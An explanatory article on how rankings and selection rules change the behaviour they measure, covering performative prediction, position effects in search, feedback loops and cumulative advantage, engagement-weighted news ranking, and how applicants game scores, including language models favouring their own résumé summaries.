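# Rankings and selection rules that change the behaviour they measure: feedback, selection bias and optimal design

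## What does it mean for a ranking or selection rule to change what it measures?

Search engines, video apps, employers, banks, universities and police forces all use rules to rank or select people, content or places. Designers usually fit these rules to past data and judge them by how well they predict new data. This works as long as using the rule doesn't change the new data, but it often does. The order of search results changes what people click, loan terms change who repays, and patrols change which crimes officers see. A prediction, score or ranking is *performative* when it changes the outcomes that its designer wanted it to predict or measure. The term was already used in philosophy and the social sciences when *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to machine learning.

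A video app puts the clip it predicts a visitor will like at the top of its list. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use this as a standard example in their survey, also called *Performative Prediction*. The prominent position makes the visitor more likely to click the clip, so the prediction helps cause the click. From the app's log alone, no one can tell which clicks the clip would have got anywhere in the list and which it got because of its position. The *position effect* is the causal effect of an item's place in a list on how often people choose it. Much viewing comes through lists like this. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, attribute about 80% of Netflix's 97 billion viewing hours in the first half of 2026 to recommendations, though the 80% figure comes from a 2015 paper.

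An employer has a different problem, because it sees only how the applicants it selects perform. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied résumé screening at a Fortune 500 firm that received about 200 applications per opening, rejected 95% of them on the résumé alone, and hired one in ten of the people it interviewed. So for a typical opening, the firm found out how ten applicants did in an interview and how one did at work, but nothing about how the other 190 would have done. If its recruiters were wrong to reject, say, everyone from a certain kind of college, its records would not show the mistake.

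The video app affects its own data through the *response channel*, in which a system changes what people do, such as what they click, how they present themselves or whether they apply at all. The employer affects its data through the *observation channel*, in which a system changes which outcomes are recorded, because only the items shown or the people selected produce any. Statisticians call the resulting records selective labels. The two channels distort data in different ways. Rejecting applicants doesn't change their ability, but it leaves them out of the data. The clicks on the top clip are all in the log, but they would have been different under another ordering.

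### Scores, cut-offs and loops

A *score* is a number that a rule assigns to each case based on its features, which are whatever the designer has on file about it. A *ranking* puts cases in order of score. A *selection rule* accepts some cases and rejects the rest. Li and colleagues describe a firm that interviews an applicant with features *x* if *s*(*x*) > *c*, where *s* is the score and *c* is the cost of an interview.

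A ranking works much like a selection rule when the list is long. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. For each request, its recommender scores several million candidate clips and sends the 10 to 20 highest to the user's phone. A clip just below the cutoff gets no viewer and yields no data from that request, much like a rejected applicant.

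One system can have both channels. A bank that charges a risky borrower a high interest rate makes default more likely, and a bank that turns the borrower down never finds out whether the loan would have been repaid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) lists both among the ways lending models affect their later training data. An experiment on the Chinese platform provides evidence of the response channel. In the spring of 2022, the platform wanted to be seen encouraging people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late, and for one week the platform added a small constant to the scores of those clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each user received at most one boosted clip, compared with about 400 videos on an ordinary day, and only 18% of the treated group saw a reminder (2% of the control group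 did). Late-night use in the treated group nevertheless rose by 14.75% relative to the control group, the opposite of what the campaign asked for.

The effect also lasted after the boost ended. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, and over those weeks the treated users' feeds held relatively more games and anime and relatively fewer videos about books and cars. Luo and colleagues explain this through the observation channel. The recommender had seldom shown celebrity content to some users, so it had few responses from which to detect that they liked it. The campaign produced those responses, which later updates used. Luo and colleagues infer the updating from the changed feeds, which is plausible but not conclusive. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose only 0.6% after the campaign, while that of games rose 3.9%. Users who had simply picked up a habit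 of watching late would also have given the recommender new data.

A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's output shapes the data from which the system computes its next output. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) defines it more narrowly, as a loop that makes past rankings look better matched to users' preferences than they were. This is the typical danger in a ranked list. Users click an item because of its position, the system records those clicks as evidence about the item, the next model ranks it high again, and the cycle repeats.

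Feedback loops don't always concentrate attention on a few winners, because their effect also depends on how well the algorithm learns from the data. Recommenders tend to fall back on popular titles, since those generate most of the data. But Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, found that better algorithms can reduce this tendency. In a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million subscribers in 2025, one group received every update to the recommendation algorithms while the other kept a frozen version. The updates shifted viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. The researchers' explanation is that a better algorithm needs less data per title to find its audience.

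### Can a public forecast come true?

The recommended video is a self-fulfilling prediction, but traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating. If a service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributes the difference to how people react to one another. Drivers want to avoid other drivers, whereas depositors who expect a run on their bank join it.

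Both kinds of prediction make accuracy a poor guide to usefulness. Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will be back in hospital within weeks, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The mortality model then looks accurate and the readmission model looks inaccurate, even though the readmission model's predictions were wrong because patients got better care.

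Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. In his 1928 thesis, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome, and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, replied that a forecaster who takes the reaction into account can still publish a forecast that comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani worked on prices, while Simon worked on election forecasts, where a published poll can draw voters toward the leader (the bandwagon effect) or toward the trailing party (the underdog effect).

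The argument needs only one function. Write *ŷ* for the published prediction and *y* for the outcome, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The *response function* R gives the outcome that each prediction causes:

*y* = R(*ŷ*)

A published forecast *ŷ* comes true if *ŷ* = R(*ŷ*), where R(*ŷ*) is the outcome that follows it. Such a forecast must exist if R is continuous and forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. On a graph with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, the outcome equals the forecast on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of R starts on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no outcome is above 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication. This argument uses the intermediate value theorem. For several quantities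 at once, the 1954 papers used a generalisation of it, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Suppose 80% of a town's drivers would take the bridge if a traffic service forecast that it would be empty, 30% would take it if the service forecast that every driver would be there, and the share falls in a straight line in between, so that R(*ŷ*) = 0.8 − 0.5*ŷ*. If the service forecasts 80%, only 40% of drivers will take the bridge, whereas a forecast of 53% will be correct to the nearest percent.

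Without continuity, there may be no forecast that comes true. If every driver takes the bridge when the forecast is below one half and nobody does otherwise, the graph of outcomes against forecasts jumps over the diagonal, and no single forecast is correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a forecaster can get around this by randomising. If the service tosses a coin to choose between publishing "just under half" and "exactly half", the bridge is full on about half the days and empty on the rest, so the forecasts are right on average. This property is called *calibration*, and it means that when a forecaster announces 50%, the event happens about half the time.

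A correct forecast may exist without the forecaster being able to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know R, including how far people believe the forecast, and may never find that out. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction can even fail to exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo's practical answer to the unknown R is an algorithm that publishes many forecasts, observes what follows each one and corrects itself. In typical versions, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so it suits an app with millions of visitors better than a finance ministry that publishes four forecasts a year.

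A forecast that comes true can still be a bad one. Suppose an event happens with exactly the probability someone announces. Announcing 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about the outcome, which is a coin toss, even though announcing 100% would have come true every time. Perdomo proves more generally that predictions can pass every calibration test and explain none of the variation in outcomes. So the 1954 result resolves Morgenstern's doubt about whether public forecasts can be right, but not which of several self-consistent forecasts is preferable.

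### Gaming and improvement

People can respond to a score in different ways, but the response function represents the public as a single quantity that goes up or down. An applicant who knows that a firm looks for programming skills can take a course, which is *improvement* because it changes the underlying quality and the measured feature with it. The applicant can also just type "Python" into the résumé, which is *gaming* because it changes the measured feature but not the quality it stands for. Both raise the score, but gaming also makes the feature less predictive, because it now appears on the files of people who lack the skill. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital version, in which a patient exaggerates symptoms to count as high-risk and receive extra follow-up care.

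Social scientists noticed this long before machines scored résumés. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the same decade that heavy use of a social indicator in decisions encourages people to corrupt both the indicator and the activity it tracks. Sociologists use the word *reactivity* for the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder applied the term in 2007 to American law schools, which had changed their spending and admissions decisions to improve the numbers used in a magazine's ranking.

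### From one forecast to a whole population

A modern scoring rule makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may respond by changing their features, their outcomes or both. A single response function cannot hold all of that. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replace it with a *distribution map*, which assigns to every possible rule the population data that result from using it. With θ (theta) for the rule:

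D(θ) = the distribution of features and outcomes in the population when rule θ is in use

Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. If D varies with θ, a designer who fits a new rule to existing data is fitting it to D(old rule), but the new rule will have to work on D(new rule). The response channel changes D(θ) itself, and the observation channel determines which part of D(θ) the designer sees. The firm that interviews ten of 200 applicants, for example, sees the features of all 200 but the interview outcomes of only those ten.

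The map simplifies by assuming that the same rule always produces the same data, however long people have lived with it, which rules out habits and slow learning. It also doesn't explain why the data change, and designers rarely know its shape. It does show, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, that a rule can achieve a low error in two ways. It can fit the population as it is, which they call learning, or it can push the population toward behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. A video app's prediction error may be low because the app's predictions match what viewers already like, or because the app has narrowed what they watch.

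Anyone designing a rule under these conditions has to decide how much weight to give the data. Designers usually rely on *retraining*, which means refitting the rule to the data produced under its previous version, perhaps until it best fits the data it produces itself. They could instead look for the rule with the smallest error once everyone has responded to it. That may require *commitment*, the ability to keep to an announced rule even when another would fit the later data better.

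The designer also has to decide how much to experiment. *Exploration* means showing or selecting uncertain cases to learn about them, but every interview takes skilled employees away from other work, and every slot for an unknown clip displaces one with a higher predicted score. The designer must also decide how to evaluate the result, since the rule influenced the data that will be used to judge it. Even a randomised trial can stop too early. If Luo and colleagues had stopped measuring when the sleep campaign ended, they would have missed eight weeks of altered feeds.

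## How far does a position in a list create the popularity it records?

To measure a position effect, researchers have to show the same item in different places to comparable people. A search company can do that on its own site, but outsiders can't edit its pages. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) worked around this with Powermeter, a browser extension that rearranges Google and Bing results on the user's computer before the page appears.

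Each time a participant searched, the Powermeter extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random and displayed it about 40 milliseconds later, a delay too short to notice. It either kept the original order or swapped the first and second results, the first and third, or the second and third. It could also hide the ads and the shopping box (a panel of products that Google shows for some searches), with or without a swap. It never added anything to a page, and it kept the same arrangement when someone reloaded a page or repeated a search.

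From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded about 57,000 searches by 85 people. The researchers dropped each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while the study was fresh in their minds. They also dropped pages that the extension could not read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks.

Google's first result drew 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when shown one place lower. The loss is 42% according to the paper's headline figure and 44% according to its detailed results.

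| Change to the page | Clicks lost by Google's first result |
|---|---|
| *All Google searches* | |
| Down one place | 42% |
| Down two places | more than 50% |
| *Searches for which Google shows a shopping box* | |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, and down one place | 53% |
| Ads and shopping box added, and down one place | 66% |

The Powermeter extension could hide ads and boxes but not add them, so the researchers calculated the effect of adding them by comparing normal pages with pages where it had hidden them. The 66% figure applies only to searches with a shopping box, which accounted for 3.2% of clicks.

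The sample was also small and far from typical. The researchers recruited people they trusted, in person or by email, who agreed to install the extension. Only about 600 of the searches were on Bing, so although the position effect looked even larger there, the estimate is rough. The European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain, which makes the Google figures more believable. A harder problem is that participants searched believing Google had put the best result first. If Google demoted good results for years, people might learn to look further down the page, and occasional random swaps can't detect that.

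Quality mattered, since Google's usual first result drew more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension put them there. But in every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. For an engine that ranked results by clicks alone, the data would therefore have supported any of the orders in the experiment. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors describe all of these rankings as close to *performatively stable*, meaning that each is about the best fit to the data that using it produces.

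### How much power does this give a platform?

The experiment grew out of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had changed its search algorithm so that rival sites dropped in the results, often by several places, while its own service appeared in an eye-catching box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

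Cases like this usually begin with a definition of the market, which is hard when a platform charges its users nothing and earns its money from advertisers. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring the platform's influence directly. *Performative power* is the largest average change in participants' behaviour that a platform can cause by changing its algorithm:

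P = sup over *f* in F of (1/N) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*; *f*))]

The sum runs over the N participants *u*. For each participant, *z*(*u*) is their behaviour under the current algorithm and *z*(*u*; *f*) is what it would be under another algorithm *f*. "dist" measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. F is the set of algorithms the platform could switch to, and "sup" takes the largest effect across that set (strictly, the least upper bound).

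An investigator has to define these terms for each case. On a video site, the participants might be viewers, and the distance might be the change in minutes they spend on extremist videos. The participants could also be the people who make the videos, and the distance might be how much they change their work to suit the algorithm. Two values of P are therefore comparable only if the terms are defined the same way for both.

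In Powermeter, the participants are searches, and *z* is 1 if the user clicks Google's usual first result and 0 otherwise. Moving that result down two places cut its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so P is at least 0.27 for the arrangements in the experiment. P could be higher, because the move may have raised clicks on that result in some searches and lowered them in others, and these effects offset each other in the average. Google could also make much bigger changes than a swap.

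In theory, P depends on people's alternatives. Hardt and colleagues modelled people who take on some burden to change how they present themselves and get a better decision from a firm. A monopolist can induce changes whose burden almost equals the value of the service to them, because their only alternative is to go without it. It has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person. With two firms offering perfect substitutes, people can leave a firm with a demanding rule for the other. Each firm then gains by asking slightly less than its rival, until neither can ask for anything and P is zero. In the standard economic model of price competition, two sellers of the same product undercut each other in the same way until the price falls to cost.

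P also limits what a firm can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues proved that if P is small, a firm that only fits its predictions to existing data does nearly as well as one that accounts for how people will respond.

The competition result doesn't apply directly to search results, because someone who clicks the top link isn't weighing Google against its rivals. Bing has far fewer users than Google, yet its position effect was no smaller in the Powermeter data. Google differs in how much of other sites' traffic passes through it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues combined this share with the position effect in a rough calculation. Their example is a comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, close to a figure in the Commission's decision, and 70% of those while it is among the top two results. If demotion and added boxes take away about 53% of those clicks, Google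 can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The 70% is an assumption, and the 53% is the 66% in the table reduced by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect in second place.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

So far the position effect has been a one-off loss or gain. It can compound if the platform uses clicks to decide the next ranking. Suppose a page ranks two articles by total clicks and breaks ties with a coin toss. Every visitor clicks one of them. Article A is better than article B, and it draws 66% of clicks when it is on top and 46% when it is below. At a tie, A therefore draws 56% on average.

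Suppose one article is a single click ahead. If the leader draws a share *p* of the clicks, its lead grows by one with probability *p* and shrinks by one with probability 1 − *p*. This is the problem of the gambler's ruin, in which a gambler with one chip keeps making one-chip bets and may or may not go broke. Let *h* be the chance that the one-click lead ever disappears. The next click may go to the other article, with probability 1 − *p*, and then the lead is gone. Otherwise the lead grows to two. To lose it, the leader must then fall from two to one and later from one to zero, and each of these drops has probability *h*. So:

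*h* = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *h*²

This equation has two solutions, *h* = 1 and *h* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is more than a half, the lead tends to grow, so it has some chance of lasting forever and the second solution is the right one.

When A is one click ahead, *p* is 0.66, so the chance that A ever loses the lead is 0.34/0.66, or 0.515, and the chance that it stays on top forever is 0.485. When B is one click ahead, *p* is 0.54, because A gets 46% of the clicks even when ranked below B. The chance that B ever loses the lead is therefore 0.46/0.54, or 0.852, and the chance that it stays on top forever is 0.148.

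Now start from a tie. The next click goes to A with probability 0.56, so A takes the lead and never loses it with probability 0.56 × 0.485 = 0.272. For B, the figure is 0.44 × 0.148 = 0.065. In all other cases the articles draw level again and the contest restarts exactly as before. The chance that B eventually wins is therefore its share of the decisive outcomes:

0.065 / (0.065 + 0.272) ≈ 0.19

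The worse article ends up permanently on top about 19% of the time. It gets there through early luck, since the two articles are tied only about three times on average, counting the start.

More data won't reveal the mistake, because each new visitor only makes the figure for the current order more precise. The log shows 54% of clicks going to B if B is on top, or 66% going to A if A is on top. Neither log contains the 56% that A would get if both articles spent equal time in each place.

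A head start makes things much worse. If B begins ten clicks ahead, perhaps because its author's friends clicked on it, the probability that A ever catches up is 0.852 to the tenth power, or about 20%. Even if A catches up, it may still lose, so B ends up on top about 84% of the time.

B can lock in its lead only because A draws less than half of the clicks when it is listed below B. Equivalently, the top place adds 20 points to A's share of clicks (66 minus 46), more than the 12-point gap between the articles' averages across the two positions (56 minus 44). If A drew 60% on top and 52% below, its average would still be 56%, but any lead B gained would tend to shrink, and A would be sure to win eventually.

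When the extension swapped Google's top two results, the second result drew more clicks on average than the first, so ranking the two by raw click counts would tend to keep whichever was already on top. But neither Google nor any other large platform ranks by raw click counts. A real system can correct its clicks for position or sometimes try the lower item on top. Old clicks may also expire, in which case no lead is permanent.

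The better article had an advantage in this example, but Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, 2026) simulated a social network where no post was better than any other. Over 60 simulated days, 1,000 users posted, commented and reacted with fixed probabilities. They picked at random from the ten posts in their feed, regardless of position. The ranking determined only which posts reached the feed, and posts became ineligible after 72 hours.

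When the feed showed the newest posts, 38% of the available posts reached at least one person. When it showed the posts with the most reactions, 1.8% did, and about half of the people who posted never had a post shown to anyone. The rank correlation between a post's reactions in its first ten hours and the number of times the feed showed it afterwards was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match.

All of this was luck, so the ranking rule alone can create *cumulative advantage*, in which early success brings later success. The simulation had no good or bad posts, so it can't show how often a good post loses to a bad one. Morini and colleagues give a similar warning about their most encouraging result, that a feed recommending what similar users had liked gave 99.7% of posts some exposure. Reactions in their simulation were random, so there were no lasting favourites for the feed to promote.

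### Eight charts for the same songs

The best evidence on cumulative advantage among real people comes from a website called Music Lab. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The other eight, called worlds, also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so each song had eight separate chances at success.

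The eight charts differed more than they would have if quality alone decided success. In a 2007 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro. It ranked 26th in quality, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts, but came first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a world. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

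Salganik and his co-authors ran the experiment twice with different layouts. The site first showed the songs in a randomly ordered grid with download counts beside them, then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in the worlds than in the group without counts, and the worlds disagreed with one another about which songs were popular. Both effects were stronger with the ordered list. A position effect could explain the difference, but so could the ordered list making it easier to see which songs were popular, since some visitors may have wanted to hear what others liked wherever it appeared on the page.

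Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether a false chart of songs could become true. They recruited 12,207 people and first let a chart form from real downloads. The chart then continued in three separate worlds. One kept the true download counts. In the other two, they reversed the chart by swapping the counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and second from last, and so on. After that, real downloads updated the counts in all three worlds.

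For most songs, the false popularity became real. Songs that had been moved up the chart attracted more downloads than in the honest world, and songs that had been moved down attracted fewer. But the very best songs recovered over time, even from the bottom of the chart. Visitors to the two inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that a misleading chart reduces a platform's business.

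Inverting the ranking gave the worst songs an enormous head start. That advantage lasted where the gap in quality between songs was small compared with the benefit of a high position. The best songs were so much better that they attracted listeners even from the bottom of the list.

### When does quality win anyway?

Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025), in *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, work with a model of markets like Music Lab that gives a more exact answer. Each visitor tries one item and then decides whether to buy it. The chance of trying item *j* is proportional to *v* × *φ*ʳ, where *v* is the visibility the platform gives the item, *φ* (phi) is its current share of all purchases, and *r* is the strength of social influence. The chance of buying it after trying it is its quality, *q*. If *r* is below 1, the market always settles at the same shares, whatever happened at the start:

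long-run share of an item ∝ (*q* × *v*)^(1/(1 − *r*))

Suppose two equally visible songs have qualities of 0.6 and 0.5. Without social influence (*r* = 0), the better song gets 55% of purchases. With *r* = 0.5, the exponent on quality is 2 and its share is 59%. With *r* = 0.9, the exponent is 10 and its share is 86%. At *r* = 1, the better song gets all the purchases. So moderate social influence exaggerates differences in quality but doesn't reverse them.

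When the exponent on purchase share is above 1, a song's chance of being tried grows faster than its share. A worse song that is far enough ahead then pulls further away, so a head start can decide the result.

A platform can move a market past this threshold through its choice of *v*. If it makes visibility proportional to *φ*ˢ, the exponents add up to *r* + *s*, which has the same effect as raising the strength of social influence from *r* to *r* + *s*. With *r* = 0.6, quality determines which songs become most popular if the platform gives all songs equal visibility. If it makes visibility proportional to share of purchases (*s* = 1), the total is 1.6, and early luck can outweigh quality.

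In the model of Zhu and colleagues, an item one purchase ahead is only slightly more likely to be tried, whereas in a ranked list an item one click ahead gets the full benefit of the higher place. This is why the worse of the two articles could win even from a tie.

The model treats quality as one number that everyone agrees on. People disagree about which songs are good, and even more about which news is good, so the result depends on whose reactions the ranking counts.

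### When a like counts for more than a click

Many platforms give extra weight to likes, shares and comments, which take more effort than a click. People with strong views tend to like, share and comment more when the subject is politics. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this weighting in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*.

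An initial experiment measured the behaviour expected to drive the loop. In it, 432 Americans saw lists of ten news articles about the same event, in random order, with two articles from each of five political positions from far left to far right. Participants clicked one article and said whether they would like or share it. People on the far left and far right said they would like or share about half of the articles they clicked, compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else.

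The position effect was mild, much weaker than on Google. An article drew about 1.09 times as many clicks as it would have one place lower, which compounds to a factor of 2.2 between the top and bottom of the list. One likely reason for the difference from Google is that people in this task chose from a short list with political labels, while someone using a search engine usually wants one good answer quickly.

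The main experiment had 1,534 participants, and each person's clicks changed the list that later participants saw. One version of the ranking counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other kept separate lists for left, centre and right, and gave an article 101 points for a click followed by a like or share and one point for a click alone. Each version ran three times on each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), with about 250 participants per run.

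When clicks alone determined the ranking, centrist articles rose to an average rank of 2.4 out of ten, while far-left and far-right articles averaged 6.0 and 7.7. In the other version, far-right articles averaged 3.2 on the right's list, and far-left articles averaged 4.1 on the left's. People on the left and right clicked extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than under the click-only ranking, mostly in place of centrist news. The clicks of people in the centre did not change significantly.

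So a loop driven by popularity doesn't have to favour extremes. The same kinds of readers, choosing from the same articles, moved centrist articles to the top under one rule and articles from their own side to the top under the other. But the experiment changed the personalisation and the value of a like together, so it can't separate their effects. In simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues, each increased extremism and polarisation, and personalisation had the larger effect. With three runs per version and topic, there is also little data on how much the results vary by chance. The participants were paid and reported what they would share, which has fewer consequences than sharing it with friends.

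In a theoretical paper from the same year, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, worked out when extra weight on likes does harm. Their readers want to learn some fact, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each reader has a rough idea of the answer, and each article contains a rough estimate. Readers prefer articles on their own side, and they like or share only those close to their own view. The ranking adds up clicks plus η (eta) times likes and shares. If μ(*y*) is how many likes and shares an article with estimate *y* tends to attract, and *f*(*y*) is how common such articles are, then in the long run:

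clicks on articles with estimate *y* ∝ (1 + η × μ(*y*)) × *f*(*y*)

When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of articles, most of which are close to the truth. As η grows, clicks shift towards the articles people like and share. If readers with extreme views are the most active, clicks form two peaks, one on each side of the truth. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average error of the articles people clicked from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's scale.

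The result reverses if everyone is equally likely to react. Most readers' views are near the truth, so their likes move accurate articles up the ranking, and the average error falls from 2.4 to 1.7. Germano and his co-authors expect this for reviews of services and for health advice that hasn't become political. They also propose taxing platforms for each like or share, which would make a high η less profitable.

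### Did Facebook's 2018 change polarise its users?

In January 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions, under the name "Meaningful Social Interactions". In the model, this change is an increase in η. Germano and colleagues looked for effects of the change in surveys from two countries.

The paper uses 26,558 interviews from Italy, held from June 2017 to June 2018, to compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after the change. In the first group, the share who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by about 5 percentage points relative to the second, from a sample average of 36%. The difference became clear only in the third month. Hostility towards other parties also rose, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the paper's table, though its text gives 0.9.

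The US analysis used six surveys from 2016 to 2019 to compare Facebook users with users of other social media. The share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose from a base of 19%, by 4 to 7 percentage points more than the share among the other users, depending on the statistical controls. The lowest estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

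The timing fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so internet use stands in for Facebook use. Italy also held a general election in March 2018. The result holds when the researchers drop the months before the vote, but the aftermath may have affected people who follow politics online differently from everyone else. In the same month, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected data on millions of Facebook users. If moderates were more likely to quit the site, its remaining users would be more extreme on average even if nobody had changed their mind. Facebook's update also gave more weight to interactions between friends, so even an estimate free of these other problems would not isolate the effect of the weight on likes and shares.

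Experiments on Facebook itself point the other way. In the three months before the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed and removed reshared posts from the feeds of others. Both changes greatly affected what people saw and clicked, but neither measurably changed their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that three months may be too short, and that the experiments involved only a small share of Facebook's users. The second point matters for any feedback loop because, when a platform changes the feeds of a few volunteers, everyone else goes on liking and sharing under the old ranking, and their reactions still determine which posts are popular. Such an experiment measures how a different feed affects one person. The surveys have weaknesses, but they cover a change that affected everybody at once.

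## How do the people and firms being ranked or screened respond?

Readers and listeners change a ranking through their clicks, but the people and firms being ranked also respond to it. Applicants rewrite their résumés, sellers change their prices, and surgeons may turn away high-risk patients. This response channel affects both the features used in the next score and who is there to be scored.

These responses are hard to study because gaming and improvement can produce the same score. To tell them apart, researchers need a second measure of quality that people have no reason to fake, or an experiment too short for quality to change.

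### Gaming

People can start gaming a score without knowing how it works. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive if they think an AI will assess them. In one study, 1,789 online workers applied to join a pool of research participants and ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that an algorithm would assess their answers, and told the rest that a person would.

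The researchers then added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes. The total ranges from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom), and 18 means no leaning either way. The median was 18 among people who expected a human assessor and 16 among those who expected an algorithm, which is equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones. The shift is small, but random assignment made the two groups equally analytical on average, so the difference comes from how people presented themselves.

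Another study added a group who described themselves without being assessed. On a seven-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks, this group averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. So people exaggerated for human assessors too, but less than half as much as for AI. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would have passed under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them would have crossed the cutoff even if the assessor had stayed the same, because they answered at least four days apart and people rarely give identical answers twice.

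Nobody had told the participants what the algorithm rewarded, so they were responding to a guess. When the researchers asked another group to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed. That group's median total was 21, compared with 20 for participants assessed by a human and 19 for those assessed by an algorithm without the writing exercise. People may therefore try to game a rule that doesn't exist, and how they do it may change with public opinion about AI even if the actual rule stays the same.

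The evidence from a real job market is weaker. Goergen and colleagues invited 1,861 freelancers on Upwork to apply for one of two event-planning jobs, which were identical except that one used AI assessment and the other used human assessment. The 278 applicants in the final sample rated themselves, on average, 4.41 out of 7 for analytical thinking under AI assessment and 4.02 under human assessment. Applicants may have adjusted their answers, or the AI label may have attracted more analytical people. The design can't separate these explanations because only about one in seven of the invited freelancers ended up in the sample.

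Applicants may have a stronger reason to change how they write. Many now use a language model to draft their résumés, and many employers use one to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written before such models were common and had several models rewrite the opening summary, leaving everything else unchanged. Each model then chose between pairs of summaries of the same candidate. After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the text, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked its own summary over the human one about 91% of the time.

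Xu and colleagues also simulated a hiring process. Each of five candidates had two résumés, one with the original summary and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model shortlisted four of the ten. Over 30 rounds in each of 24 occupations, the résumés with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Some of it may reflect better writing, because the simulation did not adjust for features of the text. But in the paired comparisons, the models also picked their own summaries in cases where human judges preferred the original.

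This gives applicants a reason to change tools, since generating a new summary takes a minute and requires no new skills or experience. But Xu and colleagues tested only models, so they did not observe whether applicants switch. The employer's own model is also not necessarily the best choice for an applicant. Models preferred their own summaries less strongly over other models' summaries than over human ones, and sometimes they preferred the other model's. GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own, and Llama 3.3 did too, by a small margin. If any of these three models did the screening, an applicant would have done at least as well using DeepSeek-V3 as using the employer's model. Newer models have replaced all three, so the finding most likely to last is probably that applicants do better using a model than using none.

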